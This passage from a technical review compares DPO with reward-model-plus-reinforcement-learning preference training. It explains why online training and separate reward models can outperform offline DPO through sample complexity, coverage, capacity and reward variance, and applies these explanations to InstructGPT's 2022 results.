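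The same asymmetry applies to text. To choose the next word well, a policy must account for the rewards of every text that could follow. DPO has to learn this function, which is more complicated than the reward, even though its loss looks like a reward model's. The two-stage method effectively searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This saves data only if networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, and Swamy and colleagues cite other work on deep learning to support that assumption.

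Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that learning a reward model can require fewer comparisons than DPO in one constructed case, where the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the error of a reward learner that exploits this can shrink as k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log(d) is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

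For real summaries, the evidence that judging is simpler than writing is indirect. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

Their explanation also predicts that the online advantage should disappear where judging is as hard as writing. They tested two cases. In the first, models wrote two-word summaries, which required little planning, and online training raised the win rate over offline DPO by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a particular reference summary's wording a response reproduces in order. A judge that knows the reference summary could copy it out. Online training brought no improvement there, but a second pass of offline DPO brought a small one, so the policy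 still had room to improve.

Both exceptions appeared as predicted. The first could also have occurred because there are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset misses fewer of them. That explanation fits the second exception less well. The ROUGE-L pairs and the pairs labelled by GPT-4o both came from the SFT model, yet an online round did improve the DPO policy with GPT-4o's labels.

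Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the related idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same network must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model with an initial one in a trillion chance of answering correctly could therefore learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never write a correct answer.

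They also trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, and a separate reward model did so in 98.0 per cent. Yet the model with the implicit reward never produced a valid route.

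Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. An ordinary reward model scores a vector that represents the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training it to favour "the shop was shut" may not raise the score of "the store was closed", and may even lower it. In tests with six language models, implicit rewards were usually less accurate than ordinary reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

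This could explain why Swamy and colleagues' reward models were more accurate even on familiar summaries. It doesn't rule out their explanation, which concerns how many comparisons each function takes to learn. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment did not vary that number, but it does show that a large gap between checking and writing isn't enough to make an implicit reward worse.

### Responses missing from the comparisons

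Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, attribute the advantage to coverage. The DPO loss is computed only from the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't measure how the probability of other responses changes. Suppose labelers compare responses A and B, and the reference policy gives a third response, C, a probability of one in a million. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that gives A 73 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent has the same loss as one that gives A 7.3 per cent of the time, B 2.7 per cent and C 90 per cent.

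The two-stage method also has no comparisons involving C, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. But reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses. With β = 1, C's score would have to be about 14 higher than the others' before the policy gave C half the time. Developers usually clip or normalise scores, which rules out a gap that large. DPO has no similar limit on its implicit reward. With this difference, the two methods allow different sets of reward functions, so the equivalence theorem doesn't apply.

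Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference policy to cover every response that any policy might give. The two-stage method needs it to cover only the responses of policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from it, where R is the largest score the reward model can give. This requirement is much weaker when β is large. With R = 1 and the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, the limit is 100 nats. A policy within that limit could always give the same response, even one with a reference probability of 4 × 10^−44, so the theorem provides little protection at the 2022 settings.

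Several research groups have found that DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected responses less probable as training goes on, which moves probability to unlabelled responses. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable when the best response is missing from the data but shares features with the preferred ones, because a model that has learned those features can move probability to it. Without such shared features, the probability may go to a bad response instead.

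To measure how much the missing penalty matters, they added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own responses. This requires no extra labels or reward model. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit task, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent, and the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49 nats. The win rate was still below published results for PPO, so poor control of the divergence seems to account for only part of the gap.

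### Network capacity and flat rewards

The two methods also fail differently when a network can't represent what it needs to learn. Shi and colleagues compare them with unlimited data and exact optimisation, measuring success by the true reward less the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
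| Policy network can't | Two-stage method at least as good | Either may be better |

If the reward model is too limited, the two-stage method optimises the wrong target, a problem DPO avoids by not training a separate reward model. If the policy is too limited, DPO may fit the less important preferences at the expense of the policy's overall value. Suppose β = 1, the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, and the best policy gives them 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the time. The network can represent only two policies, one with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent and the other with 70, 25 and 5. The first is better, falling 0.05 short of the best penalised value compared with 0.16 for the second. DPO picks the second, because the first implies that B and C are equally good when labelers prefer B to C 90 per cent of the time. With accurate rewards, the two-stage method picks the first.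 Online DPO doesn't always remove this disadvantage, even with a carefully designed method for choosing pairs.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a weakness of reinforcement learning's own. The policy learns from differences between the scores of the responses it writes. Suppose it usually writes one of two responses, and the reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49. The ranking is as accurate as it would be with scores of 1 and 0, but the variance is 2,500 times smaller, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Rescaling the scores won't help much if rare, terrible responses take up most of the range.

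They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable parameter, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may work poorly for another. Their experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters showed the same pattern. In some, training on a learned reward with more variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

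### How far simpler training can go

If the advantage comes partly from training on the policy's own responses, a simpler method that does the same should recover some of it. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested this on counting problems whose answers a program can check. The simplest method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, draws many answers from the original model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Chaudhry compared it with GRPO, the critic-free reinforcement learning method, on the same prompts:

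| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Correct answers on 300 test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Imitating correct answers, sampled once | 66.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, three rounds of new samples | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Sampling again from the improved model closed about 30 per cent of the gap with GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO's more frequent sampling (300 rounds instead of three) or from its use of wrong answers, which imitation discards. Chaudhry cites two 2025 studies in which imitating correct answers from the current policy came close to GRPO, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the task and the settings. The program makes no errors in this test, so the test avoids the problem of an inaccurate reward model. The result also covers only one model and one kind of task.

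Some published gaps probably reflect poorly tuned baselines. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO and obtained much higher scores than earlier papers had reported for it, though a gap remained in their own results.

### Why comparisons can improve on demonstrations

Either method can beat imitation of the labelers' own writing, because a model that imitates its labelers perfectly writes only as well as they do on average. Rafailov and colleagues point out that imitation can be the wrong goal. For example, a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold without repeating it in half of its answers.

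Comparisons let labelers select for quality they couldn't produce on demand. Suppose the quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution and a labeler judges without error. The best of nine responses is then about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average, and training can make responses of that quality typical. Real labelers make mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Stiennon and colleagues' results fit this account. Their model trained with comparisons usually beat the Reddit posters' own summaries, while a larger model that only imitated such summaries usually lost to them.

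Imitating the winners of comparisons captures little of this benefit. On the Reddit task, Rafailov and colleagues found that further training on the preferred summaries hardly improved the SFT model. Under the same assumptions as above, the better of two responses is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and a model that copies such responses can't do better than that. DPO also uses the rejected response, so it can learn which differences matter and move the model further in the preferred direction. Similarly, in the Olmo 3 results, imitating preferred responses lowered benchmark scores, while DPO on the same pairs raised them.

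The improvement depends on new judgments as well as on how the model is trained. Swamy and colleagues examine a method that creates comparisons without a judge by treating each demonstration as preferred to a response from the model. They prove that, with a linear loss, the method's average update is identical to that of ordinary imitation. Letting the model write responses adds nothing in that case, because nobody has judged them.

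### Applying the explanations to the 2022 results

Ouyang and colleagues did not fit a policy directly to their rankings, and DPO appeared only a year later. InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model therefore measures the combined effect of adding comparisons and reinforcement learning to imitation. The gain is consistent with an effect of labelers' selection, although differences in the training data could also have contributed. A more direct test of selection would have labelers compare InstructGPT's responses with demonstrations they had written for the same prompts.

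The 2022 InstructGPT task meets the conditions under which Swamy and colleagues expect a reward model to help. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, which is usually easier to judge than to produce, and one 6-billion-parameter reward model was good enough to improve a 175-billion-parameter policy. But the InstructGPT researchers did not compare the reward model's accuracy with that of an implicit reward.

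The most relevant evidence on coverage is that labelers rated models trained without a KL penalty poorly. Control over the policy's own responses evidently mattered, and DPO would have lacked it. On the other hand, supervised models had written most of the compared responses, so the fixed data covered the starting policy well. Under similar conditions in the GPT-4o experiment, online training from the SFT model did no better than offline DPO.

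Reward variance might have affected the three policy sizes differently, since they all learned from the same reward model. Checking this would require measuring how much the reward model's scores vary across each policy's responses to the same prompt. Win rates aren't enough, because a policy may improve slowly for many other reasons.

If capacity affects which method works better, the two-stage method should beat direct fitting for the smallest policy. That policy had 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model, so it was more likely to be the limiting part. At 175 billion parameters, the policy was much larger than the reward model, so direct fitting should catch up or move ahead. Someone could still test this by applying DPO to the 2022 rankings at each model size.
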